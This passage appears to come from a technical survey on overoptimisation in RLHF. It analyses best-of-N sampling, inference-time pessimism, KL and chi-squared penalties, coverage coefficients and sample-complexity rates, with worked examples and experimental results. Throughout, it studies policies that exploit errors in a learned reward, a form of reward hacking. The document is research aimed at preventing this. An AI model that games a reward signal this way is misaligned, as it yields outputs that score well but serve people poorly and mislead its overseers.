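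A method with a KL penalty can also need only single-policy coverage, if it adds pessimism separately. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) combines reverse KL regularisation with explicit pessimism. Under single-policy coverage, the number of samples this method needs grows with the inverse of the target error, rather than the inverse square. This result is about error in the KL-penalised objective, while Huang and colleagues' theorem is about the true reward alone.

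## Best-of-N sampling as a test of the theory

Best-of-N sampling draws N independent responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest r̂. It needs no training, and N alone limits how far the resulting policy can be from π_ref.

Best-of-N sampling can return a response y only if y is among the N draws from π_ref, which happens with probability at most N·π_ref(y|x). The density ratio between the best-of-N policy and π_ref is therefore at most N, whatever the reward model.

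If r̂ has no ties and every single response is very unlikely, we can be more exact. A response that r̂ rates above a fraction u of π_ref's responses has a density ratio of N·u^(N−1), and averaging over u gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N and C^π = N²/(2N − 1) ≈ N/2.

When some responses are likely, each response's ratio is the average of N·u^(N−1) over a range of u, and both expressions become upper bounds. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves the bound for the KL divergence.

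The divergence grows slowly with N. With a thousand responses it is at most 5.9 nats, and reaching 27 nats, the divergence of the closest policy in Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment, would take over a trillion responses. The possible gain also grows slowly. If true rewards are normally distributed, as in an analysis in *From Curiosity to Caution*, even a perfect reward model raises the average true reward by at most √(2·log N) standard deviations.

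### The misjudged response again

In the earlier example, r̂ overrates one response of probability 0.001 by 1 and is exact elsewhere. Suppose r̂ also rates this response above all others. Best-of-N then returns it whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. The average error of r̂ on the returned response is therefore also 1 − 0.999^N.

| N | Average error | Limit on KL, in nats | √(N·ε²) | N times the average error under π_ref |
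|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 693 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 7.5 | 2.2 | 5 |

At N = 693, best-of-N sampling returns the misjudged response half the time, although its KL divergence from π_ref is at most about 5.5 nats. The coverage bound √(N·ε²) is 0.83, and the actual error is 0.5.

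The last column is also an upper bound, because best-of-N sampling makes no response more than N times as likely. It is tighter than √(N·ε²) here because r̂ is wrong on only one response. If r̂ were off by 0.032 on every response, the bound in the last column would be 0.32 at N = 10, while √(N·ε²) would still be 0.1.

### How regret depends on N

For a single prompt and a comparator π* with coverage coefficient C, Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, up to constants,

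regret ≲ R_max·C·log(R_max/ε)/N + √(N·ε²),

provided N is at least a constant times C·log(R_max/ε). The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain responses as good as the comparator's. The second rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that r̂ badly overrates.

The proof compares best-of-N with a hypothetical rejection sampler that is given π* and the same N responses. The sampler accepts each response with probability π*/(M·π_ref), capped at 1, and returns the first one it accepts. Its output distribution differs from π* for two reasons. The cap removes at most C/M of π*'s probability, and the sampler accepts nothing with probability of about e^(−N/M). Setting M to N divided by a logarithm gives the first term of the bound.

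Best-of-N scores at least as high as the rival under r̂, because it takes the top-scoring response from the same set. The rival's lead in true reward is therefore at most the sum of the reward errors under the two policies. The larger error is the one under best-of-N, which is at most √(N·ε²).

The sum is smallest when N is about (2·R_max·C·log(R_max/ε)/ε)^(2/3). The regret bound is then of order

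(R_max·C·ε²·log(R_max/ε))^(1/3),

which shrinks like ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible rate is √(C·ε²). Since ε² shrinks like 1/n in the number of comparisons, halving the bound takes about eight times as many comparisons instead of four.

#### Why the slower rate is unavoidable

Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that best-of-N cannot guarantee a better rate. Their proof uses one kind of problem to rule out a better guarantee for large N and another to rule it out for small N.

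In the lower-bound example for large N, π_ref produces a bad response with probability 1/(2N), and r̂ overrates that response by √(N·ε²) and ranks it first. This adds only ε²/2 to the mean squared error, but the response appears among the N draws at least 39% of the time, and best-of-N selects it whenever it appears. Regret is therefore at least a constant times √(N·ε²).

For small N, the responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The reference policy π_ref gives response i with probability 3/4^i, and the comparator gives it with probability 1/2^i up to some cut-off. The comparator puts roughly 1/N of its probability on responses that it gives more than N times as often as π_ref does. No method that selects from N draws from π_ref can return those responses as often as the comparator does. If only those responses are valuable, any such method has a regret of order 1/N.

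For any N, either 1/N or √(N·ε²) is at least ε^(2/3). In the theorem, the problem can depend on N, so no rule that sets N from C and ε alone works well on every problem. Some value of N may still work well on a given problem, and developers who can check true rewards on test prompts may be able to find it.

#### What uniform coverage changes

The second construction needs a comparator whose density ratio has a small average but a very large maximum. With the cut-off at 20, C is about 7.7 and C∞ is about a million.

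If C∞ is small, the rival method can set M = C∞, and the cap removes nothing. The only remaining defect is that the method may accept no sample, and the probability of this falls exponentially in N instead of like 1/N. An N of order C∞·log(R_max/ε) is then enough, and regret is of order √(C∞·ε²·log(R_max/ε)). This is the best possible rate up to the logarithm, with C∞ in place of C.

For example, let C = 10, ε = 0.001 and R_max = 1, and ignore constants. The general bound is smallest at N ≈ 2,700, where it is 0.078. If C∞ is also 10, then N = 69 is enough and the bound is about 0.009.

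### Pessimism at inference time

Best-of-N uses N both to search for good responses and to limit the distance from π_ref. Huang, Block and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. Without training a model, it approximately samples from the chi-squared-regularised policy, which reweights π_ref by max(0, (r̂ − λ(x))/β). It has three steps:

1. Draw N responses from π_ref and score them with r̂.
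2. Estimate λ(x) by the number λ̂ that makes the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ̂)/β) over the N responses equal to 1.
3. Draw further responses from π_ref, accept each with probability (r̂ − λ̂)/(R_max − λ̂), or zero if that is negative, and return the first one accepted. If the method accepts none of N responses, it returns one more draw from π_ref.

Suppose five responses have learned rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, with β = 0.2 and R_max = 1. Then λ̂ = 0.4, and the weights are 0, 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. In the third step, the method accepts a response with probability 1 if its learned reward is 1, 1/2 if it is 0.7, 1/6 if it is 0.5, and 0 if it is 0.4 or less. Best-of-5 would always return the response with a learned reward of 1.

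Rejection sampling is practical here because the largest weight is at most about 1 + R_max/β. By contrast, rejection sampling from the KL-penalised policy can take about exp(R_max/β) draws.

Soft best-of-N approximates the KL-penalised policy with less computation, by choosing among N draws with probabilities λᵢ proportional to exp(r̂/β). *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that the average of Σ λᵢ·log(N·λᵢ) is an upper bound on this method's KL divergence from π_ref, and that the bound exceeds the KL-penalised policy's divergence by at most log 2. Developers can therefore estimate the bound from the scores alone. As N grows, however, the method becomes vulnerable to rare, overrated responses, as the KL-penalised policy is.

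#### What the guarantee says as N grows

Once N exceeds a constant times (R_max/β)·log(R_max/(β·ε)), the regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most of order

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

These three terms come from the chi-squared cancellation argument, and none contains N. With β = ε/√C, the bound matches the best possible rate. This choice requires knowing C and ε, but best-of-N could not guarantee the same rate even with that knowledge.

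Huang, Block and colleagues call the method scaling-monotonic, meaning that its guaranteed level of true reward does not fall as N increases. If the method exceeds that level at some N, its true reward may still fall as N increases further, but not below the guaranteed level.

For example, let r̂ be 1 for the misjudged response and 0 for every other response, while every true reward is 0. At β = 0.1, the target policy returns the misjudged response 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% under π_ref. The method therefore gets slightly worse as N grows and then stops getting worse, whereas best-of-N eventually returns that response almost every time.

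The better rate also takes more samples. In the worst case, any method that selects from samples needs at least on the order of 1/ε of them to achieve it, up to logarithmic factors, and InferenceTimePessimism needs about that many. Best-of-N reaches its slower rate with about ε^(−2/3) samples. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, InferenceTimePessimism needs 1,000 samples and Best-of-N needs 100.

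### Experiments on questions with checkable answers

Huang, Block and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K (about 1,000 school mathematics problems), the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (about 100 questions each), and 512 harder problems from MATH. They used small open base models, and reward models ranging from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ArmoRM (about 8 billion). For each question they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew subsets of N from them.

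On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the learned reward of its answers stayed high. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy kept rising or levelled off.

The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single draw from the base model, at N = 8,192. In each cell the first figure is for InferenceTimePessimism and the second for best-of-N. Standard errors are between 0.8 and 2.1.

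| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |

With OASST, taking the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random for all four base models, and pessimism prevented the loss. With the two largest reward models, plain best-of-N did about as well as pessimism or better, and its lead for Mistral-7B with ArmoRM is too large to be noise. The pattern was similar on MATH, where Mistral-7B with OASST lost 20% under best-of-N and gained 10% under pessimism. On MMLU, the differences were mostly within the error bars.

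ArmoRM may have made few serious errors among the answers it scored highest. On one GSM8K question that Huang, Block and colleagues examined, its highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so best-of-N sampling always picks a right answer when N is large enough. They acknowledge that their method can be too conservative in such cases.

The comparison also favours pessimism, because the table uses the best β for each setting but a fixed N. When N was also tuned, the two methods performed similarly.

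The theory predicts this similarity for questions whose answers are either right or wrong. If π_ref answers correctly with probability p, and the comparator is π_ref restricted to correct answers, the density ratio is 1/p for every correct answer. C and C∞ are then equal, and a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal. (Huang, Block and colleagues describe the comparator as uniform over correct answers, but the coefficients are equal only if it keeps the relative probabilities π_ref gives those answers.) The experiments therefore support the prediction that a large N can hurt performance, but they do not test the ε^(2/3) rate. A smaller trial on AlpacaEval 2.0, where answers vary in quality, was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

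### Win rate instead of average reward

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. They measure a policy by its win rate, the probability that its response has a higher true reward than one from π_ref, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error, ε_pw, which is roughly how often r̂ and r* rank two responses from π_ref differently.

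Their bound on the win-rate regret of best-of-N is, up to constants,

N·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_ref[max(0, π*/π_ref − M)], with M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

The second term is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times π_ref's. With the best N, the bound is about √(C·ε_pw), up to logarithmic factors. Sriraman and Block prove that no method of selecting from samples can guarantee a substantially better result.

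This is consistent with the ε^(2/3) lower bound because the two papers assume different things about the reward model. Overrating a response by 0.01 barely increases the mean squared error, but if it puts that response above a slightly better one, it counts as a full disagreement in ε_pw. In the problems used to prove the ε^(2/3) bound, such small errors can cause many disagreements, so the win-rate theorem gives only a weak guarantee there.

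A large N can still ruin the win rate, so Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and returning one at random from the top N/M. However large N is, no response then becomes more than about M times as likely, and the regret bound depends on N only through a 1/N term. With M = 100 and a large N, this method would return the misjudged response 10% of the time. Developers have to choose M, and a large M causes the same problem as a large N. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the dominant method where a guarantee for growing N is unnecessary.

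They also prove that the chi-squared-regularised policy can have a win-rate regret many times that of this top-fraction method, even with the best β. Its weights depend on the sizes of the reward gaps, but a win rate depends only on how the responses are ranked.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose setting the degree of pessimism for each prompt based on the distribution of learned rewards across its responses. Their method behaves more like best-of-N when high scores are rare, and more like chi-squared reweighting when many responses score near the maximum, because selection can then raise the learned reward only slightly. They report better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

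Their theoretical argument compares upper bounds on regret, but the method with the lower bound can still have the higher regret. The distribution of scores also does not show whether the high scores are correct. In the example with one misjudged response, high scores are rare, so the rule would wrongly favour best-of-N.

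## How many comparisons are needed when the KL penalty is part of the goal

The best regret bounds so far shrink like 1/√n in the number of comparisons n. Several papers since 2024 prove a rate of 1/n for KL-penalised training, some of them without pessimism. They use a different yardstick, the penalised objective from Song and colleagues' analysis of DPO,

J(π) = E_π[r*] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Let π_β be the policy that maximises J. The penalised regret of a learned policy π̂ is J(π_β) − J(π̂). This measure penalises divergence from π_ref even where the learned reward is accurate, which makes sense for developers who also want to preserve the variety of π_ref's outputs.

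By the identity behind that analysis,

J(π_β) − J(π̂) = β·KL(π̂‖π_β).

For a small change in policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. A small reward error causes a proportional change in the policy, so the penalised regret grows with the square of the error.

### A calculation with two responses

Suppose π_ref gives two responses half the time each, and the first is better by g. The learned reward has the gap backwards and rates the second higher by g. A policy that simply maximises the learned reward always gives the second response and loses g. The KL-penalised policy gives the second response with probability σ(g/β), while π_β gives it with probability σ(−g/β). The penalised regret is then exactly

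g·tanh(g/(2β)),

which is about g²/(2β) when g is well below β and about g when g is well above it. The table uses β = 0.1.

| Gap g | Loss from maximising the learned reward | Penalised regret with the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |

Estimating the gap between two close responses with a standard error of g takes about 4/g² comparisons. Suppose we want a loss of at most τ even when the estimate is off by two standard errors, as it is here. Without the penalty this takes 4/τ² comparisons, and with it about 2/(βτ). For τ = 0.001 and β = 0.1, these numbers are 4 million and 20,000. (Most papers write ε for the target τ and speak of 1/ε² and 1/ε rates.)

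Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, derive a general version. Let e = r̂ − r* be the reward error, and let π_t be the KL-penalised optimum for the reward r* + t·e, so that π_t moves from π_β to π̂ as t goes from 0 to 1. For some t in between,

penalised regret = Var_t(e)/(2β),

where Var_t(e) is the variance of the error over π_t's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. (They print the formula without the factor of 2, which makes it a valid upper bound but not an equality.) Earlier analyses, such as Xiong and colleagues', cancelled the penalty terms and bounded what was left by the average size of the error, which shrinks only like 1/√n.

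### What the data must cover

The variance in the formula is taken over responses from π_t, while reward fitting makes the error small on responses from π_ref. Coverage therefore still matters, and the results differ mainly in how they control the error under π_t.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the data cover every response. To define their coefficient D², they divide the squared difference between two candidate rewards at one response by their mean squared difference under π_ref, and take the largest such ratio over all candidates and responses. Their method first collects on the order of D²/β² comparisons from π_ref, enough to bring every reward error below β. It then trains an intermediate policy, collects on the order of 1/(βτ) comparisons of that policy's responses, and refits the reward. Because all errors are below β, π_t gives no response more than e⁴ (about 55) times as often as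 the intermediate policy does, so the second batch covers π_t. Poor coverage therefore increases only the size of the first batch. D² is of order d for a well-chosen π_ref and rewards linear in d features, but if the rewards of different responses are unrelated, it is about one divided by the smallest probability of any response under π_ref, which can make the first batch prohibitively large.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, need neither new labels nor an assumption about D². They rely on the cap of e^(1/β) on the density ratio of any KL-penalised optimum when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The cap applies to every π_t, so data from π_ref cover them all to some extent. Ordinary reward fitting followed by exact KL-penalised optimisation then achieves a penalised regret of τ with

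n = 6·(1/β)·e^(2/β + 1)·C·log(|ℛ|/δ)/τ

comparisons, where C is 1 if π_ref generated the data. The factor before C is about 120 at β = 1 but about 80 billion at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, this bound is smaller than a plain 1/τ² only when τ is below about 10^−11. Measuring each error against a draw from π_ref would reduce e^(2/β) only to e^(1/β). The simulations that Wu and colleagues report use β = 1, where the exponential is mild. They also let the learner keep collecting labels, and plain estimates had only slightly higher regret than estimates with a bonus for uncertainty.

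Pessimism can replace the exponential with the coverage of a single policy. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* uses lower-confidence rewards, which with high probability underestimate the reward of every response. As t increases, π_t shifts probability away from the responses with the largest underestimates, so the mean squared error under π_t never rises. The error is therefore largest under π_β, and covering π_β is enough. The number of samples needed is of order D²_β/(βτ), where D²_β averages the ratio in D² over π_β's responses instead of taking its maximum.

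The same paper proves that no method can avoid a coverage factor. For any C between 2 and e^(1/(4β)), there are problems on which π_β has a uniform coverage coefficient of at most C and every method needs on the order of

C·min(1/(βτ), 1/τ²)

samples once τ is small enough. Choosing C = e^(1/(4β)) shows that some exponential dependence on 1/β is unavoidable in the worst case, with or without pessimism. A small D²_β rules out such problems.

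These two results are for numerical scores, but the paper extends its analysis to comparisons. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) also proves the pessimistic 1/n rate for comparisons, with the usual factor that is exponential in the reward range. Its method protects raters' privacy by flipping some labels at random. If it flips a quarter of them, it needs four times as many comparisons.

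### Other penalties, games and several steps

With the chi-squared penalty, the penalised regret no longer depends on the coverage coefficient. The optimal policy reweights π_ref linearly, so a reward error of e changes a response's probability by about π_ref·e/β. The resulting loss is at most ε²/(2β), which is an average over π_ref's responses, and about 1/(βτ) samples are enough without pessimism. *Towards a Sharp Analysis* proves this for every penalty of the form β·E_ref[f(w)] in which the curvature of f stays above a positive constant. The KL divergence does not meet this condition because its curvature, 1/w, approaches zero as the density ratio w grows. In the paper's simulations, worse coverage increased the loss under the KL penalty but made little difference under the chi-squared penalty once the sample was large.

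For the forward KL, the curvature falls even faster, as 1/w². Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, still obtain a 1/τ rate with pessimism, but the bound contains the product of the optimum's uniform coverage coefficient and its D². Unlike under the reverse KL, β does not limit the coverage coefficient. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the forward-KL optimum gives that response about 90% of the time, however small its probability under π_ref, as long as that probability is positive. The paper's lower bound does not contain the coverage coefficient, so the upper bound may not need it.

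*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies games in which two policies compete and each pays a KL penalty. The payoff can be a win rate, so preferences need not come from a reward. The method estimates the payoffs by least squares and solves the estimated game without pessimism. Its loss shrinks like 1/n, compared with 1/√n in earlier pessimistic analyses, because each player's best response changes smoothly with the estimated payoffs, which makes the loss second order again. The data must still cover each equilibrium policy against every policy the other player could use, including one that always gives the same rare response.

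In problems with many steps, an action may lead to different states by chance. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, considers K state-action pairs and an effective horizon of H steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. If the optimum's coverage coefficient is C, every method needs on the order of K·C·H³/(τ·max(τ, β)) samples on some problems when τ is small. A pessimistic method matches this up to logarithmic factors when the data cover the optimum and β ≥ 1.4·H. This is an extremely strong penalty, since β exceeds the largest possible total reward. For smaller β, the general guarantee has H⁴ instead of H³.

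The table summarises the fast rates, omitting constants, logarithms and the exponential factor that comparisons add. The single-step rows assume rewards between 0 and 1.

| Setting | What the data must cover | Samples for a penalised regret of τ | Pessimism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, with a second batch of labels | Every response | D²/β² + 1/(βτ) | No |
| KL, fixed data | π_ref itself | e^(2/β)/(βτ) | No |
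| KL, fixed data | The penalised optimum | D²_β/(βτ) | Yes |
| Chi-squared | π_ref itself | 1/(βτ) | No |
| Forward KL | The penalised optimum | C∞·D²_β/(βτ) | Yes |
| KL-penalised game | Each equilibrium policy against every rival | Proportional to 1/τ | No |
| Many steps, β ≥ 1.4·H | The penalised optimum | K·C·H³/(βτ) | Yes |

### Why this is compatible with the failures of KL regularisation

Huang and colleagues prove that a KL penalty does not prevent overoptimisation, but Wu and colleagues prove that KL-penalised training is efficient without pessimism. The example with responses A to D shows how both can be true. Suppose again that neither B nor C appears in the comparisons and that the fit returns the wrong candidate. The penalised regret then equals the learned policy's probability of C minus its probability of B, and this difference is almost exactly the probability of C. The table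 keeps β at 0.1 while n grows.

| Comparisons n | Penalised regret | Regret in true reward against always answering A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.0034 |

For large n, the penalised regret is about e^(1/(2β))/n, or 148/n. This is the fast rate, with a constant exponential in 1/β. The regret in true reward stops falling at about 0.0033, because the KL-penalised policy answers D 0.7% of the time even when the reward error does no harm.

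Removing this bias requires a smaller β, which increases the constant. At β = 1/(2·log n), the constant equals n, and the penalised regret stays near 0.5 regardless of the number of comparisons. The fast-rate theorems assume β is fixed as n grows, while Huang and colleagues' argument allows β to depend on n and requires low regret in true reward.

Pessimism still matters when the KL penalty is part of the goal and β is small. Liu proves that, with data from π_ref, a method that uses its estimates unadjusted can lose a constant fraction of H once β falls below about H/log n, even when the optimum's coverage coefficient is a constant. The loss comes from many rarely seen actions in one state, and the pessimistic method avoids it. Song and colleagues had conjectured this kind of failure for preference data, but Liu's example uses observed rewards.

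### What a small penalised regret says about true reward

Suppose the penalised regret is at most τ. Since π_ref pays no penalty, J(π_β) is at least π_ref's true reward. Rearranging gives

E_π̂[r*] − E_ref[r*] ≥ β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) − τ.

At β = 0.1, a learned policy 3 nats from π_ref with a penalised regret of 0.001 must therefore have a true reward at least 0.299 higher than π_ref's. This rules out the severe overoptimisation in which a policy moves far from π_ref and ends up with a lower true reward.

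Against another comparator π, the guarantee is weaker:

E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ τ + β·KL(π‖π_ref).

A policy that always gives a response with probability 0.001 under π_ref has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from π_ref. At β = 0.1, a penalised regret of τ = 0.001 therefore guarantees only that the learned policy's true reward is at most about 0.69 lower than that policy's. The learned policy's true reward can also differ from that of π_β by more than τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality bounds this difference by √(τ/(2β)), which is about 0.07 here.

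To guarantee a true regret of ρ against a comparator K nats from π_ref, we can set τ = ρ/2 and β = ρ/(2K). The factor 1/(βτ) then becomes 4K/ρ², so the slow rate returns. Lowering β also moves π_β towards the responses with the highest true reward, even if π_ref almost never gives them. In the example with responses A to D, π_β almost always answers B when β is small. The fast-rate theorem then requires the data to cover B as well as the comparator A.

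The chi-squared penalty has the same limitation, although its penalised regret contains no coverage coefficient. Adding back the comparator's penalty gives

regret ≤ ε²/(2β) + (β/2)·(C^π − 1).

The best β makes this √((C^π − 1)·ε²), half the bound from the earlier cancellation argument. The bound again depends on the comparator's coverage coefficient, and because ε² shrinks like 1/n, the bound again shrinks like 1/√n.

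## How large the coefficients are for language models

The coverage bound √(C^π·ε²) is informative only if C^π is moderate. Since KL(π‖π_ref) is at most log C^π, any reported KL divergence gives a lower bound, C^π ≥ e^KL. The table gives this lower bound for the summarisation runs of Song and colleagues. The last column shows how small ε² would have to be for the coverage bound to reach 0.1, even if C^π equalled its lower bound.

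| Run | KL, in nats | C^π is at least | ε² needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO, 1.4B | 27.1 | 6 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^−14 |
| DPO, 1.4B | 44.9 | 3 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^−22 |
| HyPO, 2.8B | 49.0 | 2 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^−24 |
| DPO, 2.8B | 69.0 | 9 × 10^29 | 1 × 10^−32 |

The error ε² shrinks at best like 1/n, so even the first row requires more than 50 trillion comparisons. Shorter distances also require a very small error. In the experiments on pessimistic reward models, ordinary PPO with a KL penalty ended 9.2 nats from π_ref, so C^π was at least 9,900. A bound of 0.1 would then require a root-mean-square reward error of 0.001. With a more realistic ε² of 0.001, the bound stays below 0.1 only while C^π is below 10. Best-of-20 sampling has a C^π of roughly 10, and every policy more than 2.3 nats from π_ref has a C^π above 10.

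### Small changes at many tokens

The coefficients are large because log ratios, and therefore KL divergences, add up over the tokens of a response. The summaries in the table have at most 53 tokens, so 27 nats is an average of at least 0.5 nats per token.

Longer responses can move as far from the reference policy with much smaller changes per token. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a drift of 0.082 nats per token after a variant of DPO and calls it mild. The measurement uses the dataset's correct answers to an extraction task instead of the policy's own responses, so it only illustrates the scale. At that rate, a 100-token response would be 8 nats away, and a 500-token response would be 41 nats away, which implies a C^π of at least 6 × 10^17.

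The true coefficient can be much larger than e^KL. Suppose every response has 500 tokens, each a choice between two words. π_ref gives the two words equal probability, while π chooses the first word 60% of the time, independently at each position. Each token contributes a KL divergence of 0.02 nats and a coverage coefficient of 1.04. Over 500 tokens, the divergences add up to 10 nats, and the coefficients multiply to 1.04^500, or about 330 million, compared with about 24,000 for the lower bound e^KL.

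### Accuracy that density ratios cannot explain

Some reward models seem to remain useful at these distances, as in the run with a pessimistic reward that ended 114 nats from π_ref. If they do, labels on some responses must carry information about others.

In the two-word example, suppose the reward is a sum of separate contributions from the 500 word choices. The feature-based coefficient C_lin is then 3.2, while the corresponding quantity from density ratios, √((C^π − 1)/2), is about 12,800. Both multiply the same root-mean-square error on compared pairs, so assuming additivity makes the error bound about 4,000 times smaller.

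As in the earlier example of answer length, the data provide almost no test of that assumption. A typical response from π uses the first word 300 times, but only about one in 200,000 responses from π_ref uses it that often.

Zhan and colleagues' class-relative coefficient C_r expresses this kind of generalisation for any reward class, but nobody yet knows how to compute it for a large network. Even if the true reward were known, finding the worst candidate would require searching all the rewards the network can represent.

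Models can also generalise from misleading features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that smaller models, and models with smaller KL budgets, extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length. A length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have worsened it.

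More data from π_ref may not correct such errors. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider reward classes that do not contain the true reward. Given unlimited comparisons of π_ref's responses, the fit converges to the reward in the class that is best for those responses, which is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses.

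### Overoptimisation as a function of distance

In their 2022 experiments with a large reward model as the rater, Gao and colleagues fitted different curves for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. With d = √KL, the curve is d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning. They chose both forms empirically. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), so part of the evidence for it comes from data they had not used to choose it.

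The formulas also imply how far optimization can go past the peak before the whole gain is lost. Under best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so true reward peaked at a larger KL divergence. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at the peak or the gap there between learned and true reward.

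Gao and colleagues expect the eventual fall to come mainly from responses outside the reward model's training distribution. This fits the coverage account, although they did not test the explanation separately.

Gao and colleagues also found that policies trained by reinforcement learning overoptimised less than best-of-n at the same KL divergence, which density ratios fail to explain. At 10 nats, best-of-n has a C^π of about 30,000, and the minimum for any policy at that distance is 22,000, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning can be only slightly better covered. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that raise the KL divergence without affecting either reward, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods.

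The 2026 repetition by Aouad and colleagues sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. The best attainable reward grew slowly, roughly as √(log n), including with a 4-billion-parameter reward model and when noise had flipped a third of the labels. Under their theory, the recommended KL budget is about log(p·n), where n is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, 300,000 comparisons support only 12.6 nats, and 27 nats would take about 5 × 10^11 comparisons.

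This is the same exponential as in the coverage bound, and it arises for a similar reason. The theory assumes that every response has an independent reward, so a comparison gives information only about the two responses compared. But in the experiment, the test prompts were new and nobody had compared any of their responses, so all the gains came from generalisation. The good fit is therefore better evidence for the growth rate than for the theory's explanation of it.

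### What developers can measure instead

Ensemble disagreement has a sound justification when rewards are linear. If several reward models are trained on independent sets of comparisons, the spread in their estimates of a policy's lead is roughly proportional to C_lin/√n. In practice, the models usually share their data and architecture. If the model class doesn't contain the true reward, the models can converge on the same wrong answer as n grows, so their disagreement vanishes while the error remains. In experiments, ensembles have reduced reward hacking but not eliminated it.

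**Distance in feature space.** Developers can compute C_lin from a network's internal features without new labels, but the result is only as reliable as the features. In the earlier experiments with cautious starting policies, the measured distance from the reward model's training distribution did not track the damage from reward hacking.

**Accuracy on successive policies.** New labels on the current policy's responses test the reward model where it is in use. But accuracy on pairs of those responses can be misleading, because training tends to remove bad responses and leave pairs of more similar quality. Even a perfect reward model matches 88% of labels when the reward gap is 2, and only 62% when it is 0.5.

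A better test is to pair the new policy's responses with π_ref's and compare the win rate predicted by the learned reward with the win rate observed in the labels. This directly checks the policy's improvement over π_ref, whatever the value of C^π. With a thousand labels, the standard error of the observed win rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. The result applies only to the policy tested, because further training may favour a response that the learned reward scores wrongly but that is still too rare to affect the average.

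*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives an example of such monitoring. A judge model rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for answering questions, and an answer key showed which of the 25,600 responses in a run were correct. The reward ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 95.6% of the time. Its average stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps, so the policy did not learn to gain undeserved reward. This is good evidence that a reward can stay accurate when the policy changes. But questions with checkable answers are an easy case, and 100 steps may not change a policy very much.

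The in-distribution error may also help predict how well a reward model withstands optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand it equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

### Labelling the current policy's responses

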